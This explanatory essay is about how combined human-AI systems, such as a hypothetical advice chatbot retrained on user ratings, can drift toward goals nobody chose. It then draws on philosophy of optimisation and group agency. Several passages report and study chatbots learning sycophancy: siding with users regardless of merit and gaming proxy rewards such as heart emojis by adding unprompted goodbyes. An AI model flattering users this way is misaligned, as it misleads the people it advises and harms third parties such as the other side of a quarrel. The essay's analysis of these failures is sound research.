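# Combined human and AI systems as optimisers, and how their goals drift

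## The parts of a combined system and the question it raises

A combined human and AI system consists of AI models, the people who use them, the measures used to judge the results, and the institutions that build and deploy the models. Most AI in daily use is part of such a system. Researchers in AI safety, economics and philosophy are interested in these systems because the whole can move steadily towards a result that none of the people in it chose, and that result can change over time.

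In a hypothetical example, a company runs a chatbot that gives everyday advice. Users can rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company uses a dashboard to track the share of ratings that are thumbs-up and the share of users who come back within a week. Each month, engineers train a few new versions, partly on the ratings, and test each one on a small group of users. Managers then release the version with the best numbers.

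Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right. One version of the chatbot replies that the user was rude and should probably apologise. Another replies that the user's anger was understandable. Users press thumbs-up slightly more often for the second kind of reply, so the second version wins that month. The next month's versions are all built from it, and the winner is again a little more sympathetic than the rest. After two years the chatbot tells nearly everybody that they are in the right, though no engineer instructed it to flatter them. Users wanted advice and pressed thumbs-up when they liked an answer. The managers, who wanted a better product, took the higher ratings as a sign that it was improving.

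*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but smaller case at Meta, where a team trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users attach to about one in a thousand of its messages. The team chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. It then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the hearts carried, and tested them on live users. The version with the most weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the version with none. Its tone was also more "bubbly", its helpfulness score was 16% lower, and the word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies instead of 0.72%, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, so the model learned to be friendlier but also to say goodbye, which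 nobody at Meta had asked for. Unlike the invented company, the Meta team read the conversations, noticed the goodbyes and judged a milder version to be the better balance.

### What each part contributes

The model supplies the answers, and because they vary, people can choose between them. Engineers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, so it can behave in ways they did not plan. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) describe such systems as having degrees of agency to counter the view that developers fully control what they build. They add that this does not reduce the developers' responsibility.

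Users supply the judgements, and they tend to favour replies that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, who either imagined themselves in a personal conflict or discussed a real one with an AI. Some received replies that took their side and others did not. People rated the replies that took their side roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. When the reply came openly from an AI, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to it, though this figure measures intention rather than actual return visits.

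A measure turns many judgements into one number that a manager can read. It is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing someone wants. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people got what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to something useful. They often do, but they also come back to something that flatters them, and a dashboard shows both kinds of return visit the same way.

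Institutions decide which measures count, pay for the training and choose which version to release. They include the company, its investors, its competitors and regulators, all of which face pressures of their own. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and credits them to a "flywheel" of computing power, research, products and monetisation. A company that depends on this kind of growth has a reason to reward return visits, even if none of its managers wants the model to flatter users.

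### How ratings become behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps of training. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signal may come from a check of correctness, a safety test or users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and developers usually combine several signals with different weights. In training on feedback, the signal comes from people's reactions. Because few users rate answers, engineers commonly train a second model to predict the rating and use its prediction as the reward.

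Training can considerably amplify a slight bias in the feedback. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the arithmetic in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the case calls for something else.) In the idealised version of the method, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A higher β makes training favour high-reward answers more strongly. Suppose the chatbot at first gives a blunt answer and a flattering answer equally often, and people who see both prefer the flattering one 55 times in 100. The standard way of turning such comparisons into rewards gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.2 higher. With these same user preferences, the trained chatbot flatters 55% of the time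 when β is 1, 73% when β is 5 and 88% when β is 10.

The leaning does not always favour flattery. When Shapira and his co-authors scored answers with publicly available reward models, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's mistake on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts that contained one. On the rest it favoured correcting the mistake, and optimising harder for the reward made those answers more accurate. They also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs button under a chat.

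Before a release, companies often run an A/B test, in which they give two versions to randomly assigned groups of users and compare the numbers. Random assignment makes the test a good way to find out whether a change raises ratings, but the test can't detect effects that nobody records. In 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model did well in such a test and then proved so flattering that the company withdrew it.

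The winning version produces the next conversations, users rate them, and the ratings train the next version. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or incentives that shape its later outputs. The people in the loop can change too. In the invented company, users who dislike flattery may leave, and the ratings then come from those who enjoy it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case from medicine in which each step is ordinary. Young radiologists learn to read scans that an AI has already marked, older ones lose practice, both groups come to confirm what the AI suggests, and the AI learns from their confirmations.

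### Aligned with whom

Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves the aims of a named person or group. There is no sharp line between aligned and misaligned systems, and a system can serve one group while harming another.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, build their account on the second point. They distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, which concerns everyone the system affects, including people who never agreed to be part of it. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If he is dismayed, the system has failed him, because the goal he gave it was too narrow. If he doesn't mind and carries on, the same software with the same effects serves him well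 but has failed society.

The chatbot company fits either version. Its managers may be horrified to learn what the chatbot tells people, or they may be content with the revenue. Either way, the sister in the quarrel suffers a harm that the ratings don't measure. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, participants who discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering model were afterwards about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to the other model. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction, such as the sister, an externality.

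Alignment with society is harder to define than alignment with an operator, because people in a society disagree. No voting rule or formula reliably turns many people's preferences into one consistent ranking of all the options. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it does not go against choices that people generally agree on. They also treat the operator as a single entity for simplicity, though they acknowledge that different parties may create, run and control a system. This simplification is inaccurate for a combined system. The chatbot's operator is a group of engineers, managers and investors with somewhat different aims, and the company's actions may match none of those aims.

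### Where the question comes from

People worried about such results long before AI. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons described herders who each sensibly add animals to a shared pasture until the grass gives out, and critics of markets have used the image ever since. A parallel worry about bureaucracies is that delegates need some freedom to be useful, as Max Weber had observed by 1922, according to Korinek and Balwit, and this freedom causes trouble when a delegate's aims differ from those of the person in charge. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how owners can get managers to act in the owners' interest when the owners cannot watch everything the managers do.

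Trivedi and colleagues note that classical work on AI safety concentrated on a single machine with the wrong objective. From about 2019, some researchers began to look at the machine's surroundings. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew attention to structural causes of harm such as economic incentives, and in 2021 Andrew Critch described scenarios in which competition among many companies and their AI systems causes the harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) called for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning the alignment of whole societies that have both human and artificial components. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argued that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation operating it can still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the most general form of the claim, that alignment "does not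 generally compose", so aligned systems can together form a troublesome collective.

### Three questions about the chatbot company

The first question is whether the company, its users, its dashboard and its chatbot together form something that optimises. One test would be for an engineer to replace the flattering chatbot with a blunt one and change nothing else. If two more years of ratings and releases brought the flattery back, there would be some reason to describe the whole system as heading for flattery. A sceptic will answer that only the people have goals, and that the flattery is the unwelcome result of a series of ordinary decisions. Korinek and Balwit count anything as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A business meets this low bar, though a rock seldom does. The sceptic can accept that the description is useful and still deny that the goal is real.

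Goal drift means that the combined system's goal, if it has one, changes without anyone deciding to change it. In the first month, "give advice that people find useful" might best predict the chatbot's behaviour, and by the twenty-fourth, "make people feel that they are right" might predict it best. Alternatively, the system might have pursued high ratings from the start and merely got better at it. Both descriptions fit the same two years of releases, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen next if, say, users grew tired of praise.

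It is also unclear whether anyone could trace the change to particular parts. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected online discussions in which users variously blamed ChatGPT's flattery on its training, on a business decision to keep people engaged, and on users themselves. Measurements have not settled the question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where the user deserved agreement. Placing a profile of the user before the question, which is the institution's choice and not the raters', raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 points across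 14 models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training to find where flattery originates. Before preference training, the models' scores on tests of flattery were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The result suggests that the earlier training texts, which developers chose, are a more likely source of flattery than users' preferences. It does not rule out the ratings as a cause in the invented company, where managers also select among versions month after month, because the study did not examine that process. Outsiders who have only the finished model cannot repeat the test, because it requires a saved copy of the model from every stage of training.

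## What makes a system an optimiser when nobody is in charge of it

In everyday speech, to optimise is to try to make something as good as possible. That doesn't describe the chatbot company well, because nobody there was trying to produce flattery. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without requiring anyone to try. Flint looks at a whole physical system, including any people in it, and considers where it ends up and how easily something could knock it off course.

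### Flint's definition

Flint's definition of an optimising system starts with a configuration space, the set of all states the system could be in. For a ball in a valley, these are the places where the ball could be. The basin of attraction is the part of that space from which the system moves towards a much smaller target set of states. For the ball, the basin is the valley's slopes and the target set is the bottom. The system must also keep moving towards the target set when disturbed, as the ball does if someone nudges it on its way down. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because if someone moves one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else.

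Flint's most exact example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly shifts the guess so that its square gets closer to 2, until it reaches 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, which would wreck most software, it still arrives at the same answer. Flint puts every number the computer can store inside the basin, but the basin is smaller than that, because a negative guess leads to minus 1.41421356 and a guess of 100 makes the program overshoot by more at every step. All basins have an edge, and in Flint's terms a system that crosses its edge dies.

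Flint treats the optimiser and the thing being optimised as one system, whereas people usually picture one thing working on another, such as an engineer improving a bridge. He imagines a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The system is the crew and the house together. If an intruder pulls down a wall at night, the crew rebuild it in the morning. Somebody intends the result here, but the definition would apply just as well if nobody did.

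So the question of which part is the optimiser often has no answer. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimises for income, since people need a liver to earn money. Flint replies that this is like asking whether a car's fuel pump is the part that does the driving. Similarly, the chatbot's flattery may depend on the company's dashboard, but it also depends on the users, the model and the people who choose what to release.

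### A thermostat, a tree and a recommendation feed

In a room with a heater and a thermostat set to 20°C, the configuration space covers the temperature of the room and the state of the equipment. The basin includes any temperature from which the heater can bring the room to 20°C, and the target set is the narrow band around that figure. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room cools and then recovers, but if the window stays open all January, the heater may never bring the room back to 20°C. The equipment is easy to tell apart from the air it heats, and it tolerates less disturbance. The air can cool by several degrees without lasting effect, but one cut wire stops the heating.

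A tree has no such division. Flint imagines one growing in a sealed space 100 metres on each side. Almost all possible arrangements of the atoms inside are gas, and only a tiny share contain a full-grown tree. A seed or sapling will still develop into one, and if someone cuts the trunk at its base, the stump may sprout a new trunk. The tree's DNA sits in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the cell, so it isn't a separate part in charge. A sealed tree would eventually run out of energy and die, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. A company needs the same assumption or limit, because it lasts only while someone pays its bills.

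Suppose a video app uses a model to predict how long each viewer will watch each video, and fills the viewer's recommendation feed with the videos that have the longest predicted watch times. Engineers retrain the model on what people then watch. The configuration space includes the model, the viewers' habits and the uploaded videos. The target set is the feeds that keep people watching for a long time, a tiny share of all possible feeds. If a fault wipes a viewer's history, the feed is dull for a few days and then recovers. If the app bans its most popular channel, viewing falls until the model finds substitutes and other uploaders copy what worked.

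Once training is over, the ranking model alone would not be an optimising system. Flint says the same of a network that identifies faces in photographs, because it only turns an input into an output. The feed is an optimising system because it also includes the retraining, the viewers and the uploaders. Over an afternoon, it makes sense to say that the model acts on the viewer, much as a heater acts on the air. Over a year, viewers' choices also change the model and uploaders adjust to both, so the feed becomes more like the tree, in which no separate part does the optimising.

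### Measuring optimisation in bits

Flint's definition does not give a figure for how much optimising a system has done. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes one. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by how much the optimiser prefers them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that came about, and divide by the total. This gives p, the chance of doing as well at random, and the amount of optimisation is then:

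bits = log₂(1/p)

Halving the chance adds one bit to the score. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance scores about 19.9 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which someone gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits.

Suppose the chatbot company trains four versions each month and releases the one with the best ratings. A random pick would match that choice one time in four, so each month's choice is worth 2 bits. Two years of such choices add up to at most 48 bits, or odds of one in 281 trillion, though no manager made a decision worth more than 2 bits. The true total is probably lower, because other series of picks could have led to ratings just as high.

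The score depends on what "at random" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if they take some standard action. A reader commented beneath it that choosing this default is most of the problem, because a taco is much harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters nearly everybody gets a high score if the default makes blunt and flattering answers equally likely. But Yang and colleagues found that three models flattered nearly as much in tests before preference training as afterwards. If one of those earlier models is the default, the same chatbot gets a low score because its flattery was already likely.

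The measure also needs a ranking of outcomes, which nobody can observe directly in a tree or a company. Yudkowsky proposes guessing the ranking from some of the evidence, then checking whether the guess predicts the rest.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that people use the word "optimiser" for two different activities. In selection, a process can try many options, score each one and keep the best. For example, a program can test thousands of bridge designs in simulation, where testing a bad design uses only computing time. In control, a process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile steers by its sensors along a single path, and each turn affects where it can go next. Optimisation is easier to measure in bits for selection, because the options can be counted, while for the missile someone has to decide which hypothetical flights to compare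 it with.

A company that runs A/B tests both selects and controls. It selects within a month, when it builds several versions and compares their results. Over two years it controls, because it has only one history. Each winner is the starting point for the next month's versions, and users who have had a year of sympathetic answers may rate differently from users who haven't. The trials also have consequences, since real people take advice from the losing versions. Demski classes the multi-armed bandit problem as control for a similar reason. In that problem, a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while accepting the result of every pull.

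Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and both analyses are useful here. Analysed as selection, the company's process did nothing odd, because each winner got better ratings than its rivals. The move towards flattery is visible only over the whole series of monthly tests, and no single test compares that series with a different one.

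Control also doesn't require a description of the target anywhere in the system. Demski points out that plants achieve complicated things without one, so searching the company's documents for a plan to flatter people would reveal little about whether the company is optimising for flattery. He was responding to researchers who reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches among options using an objective represented inside it. The company meets this stricter definition too, since its managers compare versions by a number on a dashboard, though the objective represented there is high ratings rather than flattery.

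### Objections to the definition

If someone heats one end of a metal bar and leaves it to cool, the heat spreads until the whole bar is at the same temperature. This happens from almost any starting pattern, even if someone warms a spot while the heat is spreading. By Flint's definition, the bar seems to be optimising for an even temperature.

Flint could reply, as he does about the universe as a whole, that the target set isn't small, because almost every way of sharing out energy among the atoms gives a nearly even temperature. This works if one counts arrangements of atoms but not if one counts patterns of temperature, and Flint gives no general rule for choosing between them. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, accepts that such systems are optimisers, though boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class.

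Yudkowsky's essay has what seems to me a more useful way to sort the cases.

Calling a system an optimiser is useful when people can't predict its next steps in detail but can still predict where it will end up, even if they disturb it. A coin that always lands heads can be predicted without giving it a goal. A physicist can calculate the bar's temperature at every moment, so calling the bar an optimiser adds nothing. Nobody could have predicted exactly which version the chatbot company would release in its ninth month, but someone who knew how users rate answers might have predicted the flattery. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the label depend on the observer. A mind that could model every human brain in detail would not need to call people optimisers either.

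The way someone describes a system can also inflate its score. Suppose the company's office has ten status lights that switch off every night. Including them in the description multiplies the number of possible starting states by 1,024 but doesn't change the number of end states. The company now seems to have done ten more bits of optimising, though its business hasn't changed. One remedy is to require the simplest adequate description, but people can disagree about which description is simplest.

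The observer also chooses the target. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. But thin air gradually drags a low satellite down, so it reliably heads for the target set "wreckage on the ground". If engineers add thrusters that correct its path, it heads for a particular orbit instead. Someone could declare that whatever a system did was its target, which would make everything an optimiser. Dovetail doesn't regard this as a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it. A practical safeguard is to name the target before disturbing the system.

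Some calculations look like optimising but don't fit the definition. For example, a program can use algebra to find the lowest point of a curve directly, with no rough guess to improve or disturb. A defender of the definition could reply that the computer still passes through a series of physical states, but it is hard to say what the wider basin around the answer would be. This gap matters little for combined systems, because companies repeatedly release, measure and adjust their products.

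A reviewer commenting beneath Flint's essay points out that Flint's target set is what mathematicians call an attractor, and that persistence is not a separate condition, since a system still in the attractor's basin must head for the target anyway. The reviewer objects that pandemics and runaway global warming would also be optimisers on this definition, though they call for very different remedies from AI. The reviewer thinks an agent must also learn, meaning it can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

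The chatbot company does some of this. In a country where users disliked flattery, the same monthly tests would probably lead it to make a blunter chatbot. That is a reason to think its target is high ratings, and flattery is how it gets them from its current users.

### Changing the target

Flint also considers how easily someone could give a system a new target, which he calls retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place. Someone would have to reshape the valley to send a ball to a different spot, or alter the DNA in all of a tree's cells to change the shape of its leaves. Flint uses retargetability to compare optimising systems, but some researchers treat it as the mark of a real agent. Retargetability separates the thermostat, which has a dial for changing its target, from the metal bar, which has no such control.

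The chatbot company has a dial too. Its managers could replace thumbs-up ratings with, say, the share of users who report a month later that the advice helped. With the same staff, computers and monthly tests, the company would then probably move toward a different outcome. Meta's engineers made a similar change on a small scale when they adjusted only the weight on heart emojis and got a more effusive chatbot.

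A strong optimiser can be hard to redirect to a new goal. A chess program is fast largely because it uses shortcuts that only help it win, and its stored table of endgames would be useless if its owner wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible. A company that has hired people and organised itself around one measure for ten years might have the same trouble. So although being easy to redirect is good evidence that a system is an optimiser, being hard to redirect is only weak evidence that it isn't.

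### Functions, purposes and side effects

Social scientists argued about similar questions long before Flint. A functional explanation accounts for a practice by its effects. The sociologist Robert Merton, for example, suggested that a rain dance may continue because it holds a group together, even though it brings no rain.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster attacked the careless use of such explanations in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982). Some Marxist writers explained a policy by showing that it benefited the capitalist class. Elster objected that many things benefit somebody by accident. He argued that the benefit explains the policy only if it helps keep the policy going through a feedback loop that the writer can name. He thought social scientists had rarely shown such a loop.

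The philosopher G. A. Cohen had defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that people can have good evidence that something happens because of its effects before they know the mechanism. Suppose factories in an industry grow whenever growth would cut their costs, and not otherwise. That is a reason to believe they grow because growth cuts costs, even if nobody yet knows whether managers planned it or firms with lower costs drove out the rest. Elster replied that unless we know the mechanism, we can't rule out a hidden common cause that would produce the same pattern.

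The loop in the chatbot company is easy to identify, since it runs through the ratings. Showing that the loop caused the flattery is harder, because the training texts might have caused it instead. Cohen's position is more useful to outsiders, who can see how a product behaves but not its training records. They can gather evidence that a result keeps returning, then look for the mechanism.

The British management consultant Stafford Beer wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised this slogan in 2025. He pointed out that a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients is trying to cure as many as it can, not just two-thirds, and falls short because cancer is hard to cure.

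Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025) answers defenders of the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". One of his examples is Iran's intelligence service, which has often failed to stop Israeli infiltration. Someone who assumes that it is trying to stop infiltration will expect it to question guards and intercept messages, and will predict its behaviour better than someone who looks only at its failures. It can also be unclear which system a critic means. An affordable housing bureau may make homes slightly cheaper while the wider system of homeowners, investors and planning rules makes them much more expensive.

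One reader defended the slogan by citing the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that the best way to find a system's purpose is to watch how it behaves. The reader added that some systems seem to adapt and carry on towards the same result when people push against them. Alexander agreed that this makes sense for a system with no designer and no people in it. He also thought it useful to discuss results that nobody involved wants, such as an arms race, but doubted that "purpose" was the right word for them.

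Alexander is right that the slogan confuses aims with side effects. Flint's idea of persistence helps us separate them, because we can check what the system brings back after someone changes it. If a new drug raised the hospital's cure rate to 80%, nothing in the hospital would work to bring it back down to two-thirds. If New York switched to electric buses, nobody would try to restore the exhaust fumes, but if the city cancelled a busy route, passengers would press for its return.

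### A test by replacement

This suggests a test for the chatbot company. The experimenter first writes down how to measure the result, such as by the share of quarrels in which the chatbot sides with the user, and decides how long to wait for it to return after a change. They then change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| Change | What it means if the flattery returns | What else might explain the return |
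|---|---|---|
| Replace the managers and engineers | It did not depend on those particular people | The new staff have the same habits as the old |
| Swap in a blunt model | It did not depend on that particular model | Later versions learn flattery from their training texts |
| Filter out open praise | The system can reach the same result another way, such as by ignoring the sister's side | The chatbot was already doing this before the filter |

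Blocking a route is the most demanding of these changes. A barrier across Flint's valley stops a rolling ball, but a capable robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. The more kinds of obstacle a system can get round, the stronger the case for calling it an optimiser.

If the flattery doesn't return, the company may still have been an optimising system, because the change may have pushed it out of its basin. Replacing every user at once, for example, could remove the preferences that sustained the flattery. Another check is to keep the same staff, model and users but choose versions by something other than ratings. If the flattery fades, the ratings were probably sustaining it, which is the kind of mechanism Elster wanted. If it continues, the cause is more likely something else, perhaps the training texts.

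The experimenter can't observe what the company would have done without the change, so they also need a comparison, such as a similar product that nobody has altered. Few outsiders could arrange such an experiment. But staff leave, companies switch models and regulators ban practices anyway, and anyone who recorded the result before such a change can check whether it returns afterwards.

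## When a group has a goal of its own

An optimising system doesn't need a goal. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets Flint's definition, but few people would say that the ball was trying to get there. An observer who knows a system's goal should know more than where the system usually ends up. They should be able to explain why it does one thing rather than another, and predict what it would do if its surroundings changed. For example, someone who knows that the chatbot company is after high ratings rather than flattery itself can predict that the flattery would fade if users grew tired of it.

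There are three main accounts of when a group has a goal. For the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group has a goal if something in it works like beliefs and desires. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, thought an organisation's goal was the whole list of requirements its decisions have to meet. On the third account, a group has a goal if assuming that goal is a good way to predict what it does.

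### Groups with views of their own

*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) sets out an account of agency that *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends to machines. On this account, an agent must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be, and it must be able to act on the two together. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. The definition doesn't require a brain. A company's market research can serve as its representations and its budget and targets as its motivations, while its staff carry out the actions.

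Many groups fail these conditions. List doesn't count the pedestrians on a street as an agent, because treating them as one doesn't explain where they go. Villagers who cooperate to provide something for the whole village don't count either, because the agents are still the individual villagers. The chatbot company probably meets the conditions, but its users are more like the pedestrians. So List's account supports calling the company an agent, with the users' ratings as part of its information about the world. It gives less support to treating the company and its users as a single agent.

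The discursive dilemma shows why a group's view can't simply be the view of most of its members. Suppose a social media company has a three-member panel that removes a post only if it is both false and harmful, and the members judge one post as follows.

| Member | Is it false? | Is it harmful? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
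| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members think the post is false and most think it is harmful, so under its own rule the panel should remove it. Yet most members vote to keep it, and none of them has made a mistake in reasoning.

The panel can avoid contradicting itself by choosing a procedure. If it votes on the two questions and then applies the rule, it removes the post against the wishes of two of its three members. If it votes only on removal, it keeps the post but can't explain why to someone who complained, because no majority thinks the post is true or that it is harmless.

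With a third question, the panel can reach a decision that no member supports. Suppose a post must also have spread widely before the panel removes it. Ana thinks a particular post is false and harmful but hasn't spread widely. Ben thinks it is false and has spread widely but is harmless. Carla thinks it is harmful and has spread widely but is true. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so a panel that votes question by question removes the post, even though each member, applying the same rule alone, would have kept it.

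List connects cases like this to a set of impossibility results. They show that a group generally can't have consistent views if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that question, whether by majority vote or a similar rule. A consistent group's views still depend entirely on what its members think, but its view on one question may depend on their views on several.

After a single vote, a sceptic can fairly say that the panel has no opinion about the post, and that three people simply agreed to a procedure that produced a result they don't like. This is less convincing once the panel has decided a thousand cases and tries to keep its rulings consistent, because someone predicting the next ruling would then probably learn more from the earlier rulings than from asking the members what they think.

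The arithmetic would be the same if some of the members were machines. The company could give Carla's seat to a language model, or use one model to judge falsity, another to judge harm and a line of code to combine their answers. List suggests that a group agent is itself a kind of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics, and expects new technology to blur the boundary between the two. List also notes that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design an AI system and put it into operation. A combined system contains both relationships, since the managers are part of the chatbot company but not part of the chatbot.

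### Whether the agency is real

List argues that group agents are real and not just figures of speech. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations have done the same with the United States and the Soviet Union. If nobody can explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one, the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in electromagnetic fields.

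This argument holds only if no other explanation works as well. A detailed account of every manager's bonus, habits and instructions might explain a small firm's behaviour without mentioning the firm's goals. Nobody could assemble such an account for a large firm, but that might only be because people have limited time and information.

Others deny that groups have intentions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes an exchange between two philosophers. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in people, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind to hold them. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, also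 questions whether groups really exist, contrasting List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals synchronise their intentions.

Velasquez's objection is strongest when the issue is blame. Philosophers are now discussing blame for mixed groups too. The University of Oxford's workshop programme *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) lists a talk on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. The objection is weaker when the issue is prediction, because we might predict a company's next move just as well from an as-if goal as from a conscious one.

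### Goals as lists of requirements

List's three conditions describe what a group needs in order to have a goal, but they don't help much in identifying that goal. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon argued that people who call profit a company's goal are picking one item from a larger set, and that the choice is largely arbitrary.

One of Simon's examples is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Put this way, low cost looks like the goal and the nutrients look like conditions on it. Someone could also fix the budget and look for the most nourishing diet it will buy, and might end up eating the same meals. Simon thought it was clearer to call the whole set of requirements the goal.

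Different people in an organisation usually look after different requirements. At the chatbot company, lawyers check that the chatbot doesn't give illegal advice, engineers make sure that it replies within two seconds, accountants limit the cost of each conversation and managers watch the ratings. Nobody works with the whole list, so on Simon's account the company can have a goal that no single employee could state in full.

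The account also helps explain how the company came to flatter people without anyone choosing to. Flattery broke none of the requirements, and no department was responsible for noticing the harm to the sister in the quarrel because it wasn't on anybody's list.

The account doesn't predict which chatbot the company will build, because many different chatbots would meet the same list of requirements. Simon thought people often settle for an option that is good enough, and *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) notes that he offered this "satisficing" as an alternative to the economists' idea of maximising. But the chatbot company releases the version with the highest ratings, rather than the first version with acceptable ones.

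*Bureaucracy in Quest for Feasibility* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2012) models an organisation whose head tries to optimise something under constraints, while its bureaucracy tries only to make a great many small decisions without violating any of those constraints. Even this is computationally hard, so bureaucracies often rely on what they did in past cases. An outsider who studied only the bureaucracy would see requirements and precedents but no objective.

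Making a target easier to meet should show whether it is a requirement or an objective. Suppose faster computers cut the chatbot's reply time from two seconds to one. If speed is only a requirement, engineers will probably use the spare second for something else, such as running a larger model that gets better ratings. If the company is trying to be as fast as possible, it will keep the faster replies. Ratings are probably an objective, since the company's managers always want better ones.

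### Goals that predict behaviour

The third account starts with a test that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. An observer assumes that something has beliefs and desires and works out what it would then do. If this predicts the thing's behaviour well in many situations, Dennett counts it as an agent. The method is nearly indispensable for predicting a chess opponent but adds nothing for a volcano, which geology predicts better. List accepts the test as good evidence of agency but not as a definition, because on List's account an agent must actually have the three features.

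The test is vague about how good the predictions must be and what they should cover. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make it more precise by asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The firm is an agent by this definition and the rock is not.

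They illustrate the idea with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. Heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time and heading left gets it 30%, so a mouse that wants cheese heads right. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts heading left, that is evidence that it was heading for the cheese and not just for the right-hand square.

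Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where the observer draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as it did before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it count as an agent together. The same is true of many AI models and their training, so the chatbot company's monthly retraining belongs in the system here, as retraining did under Flint's definition.

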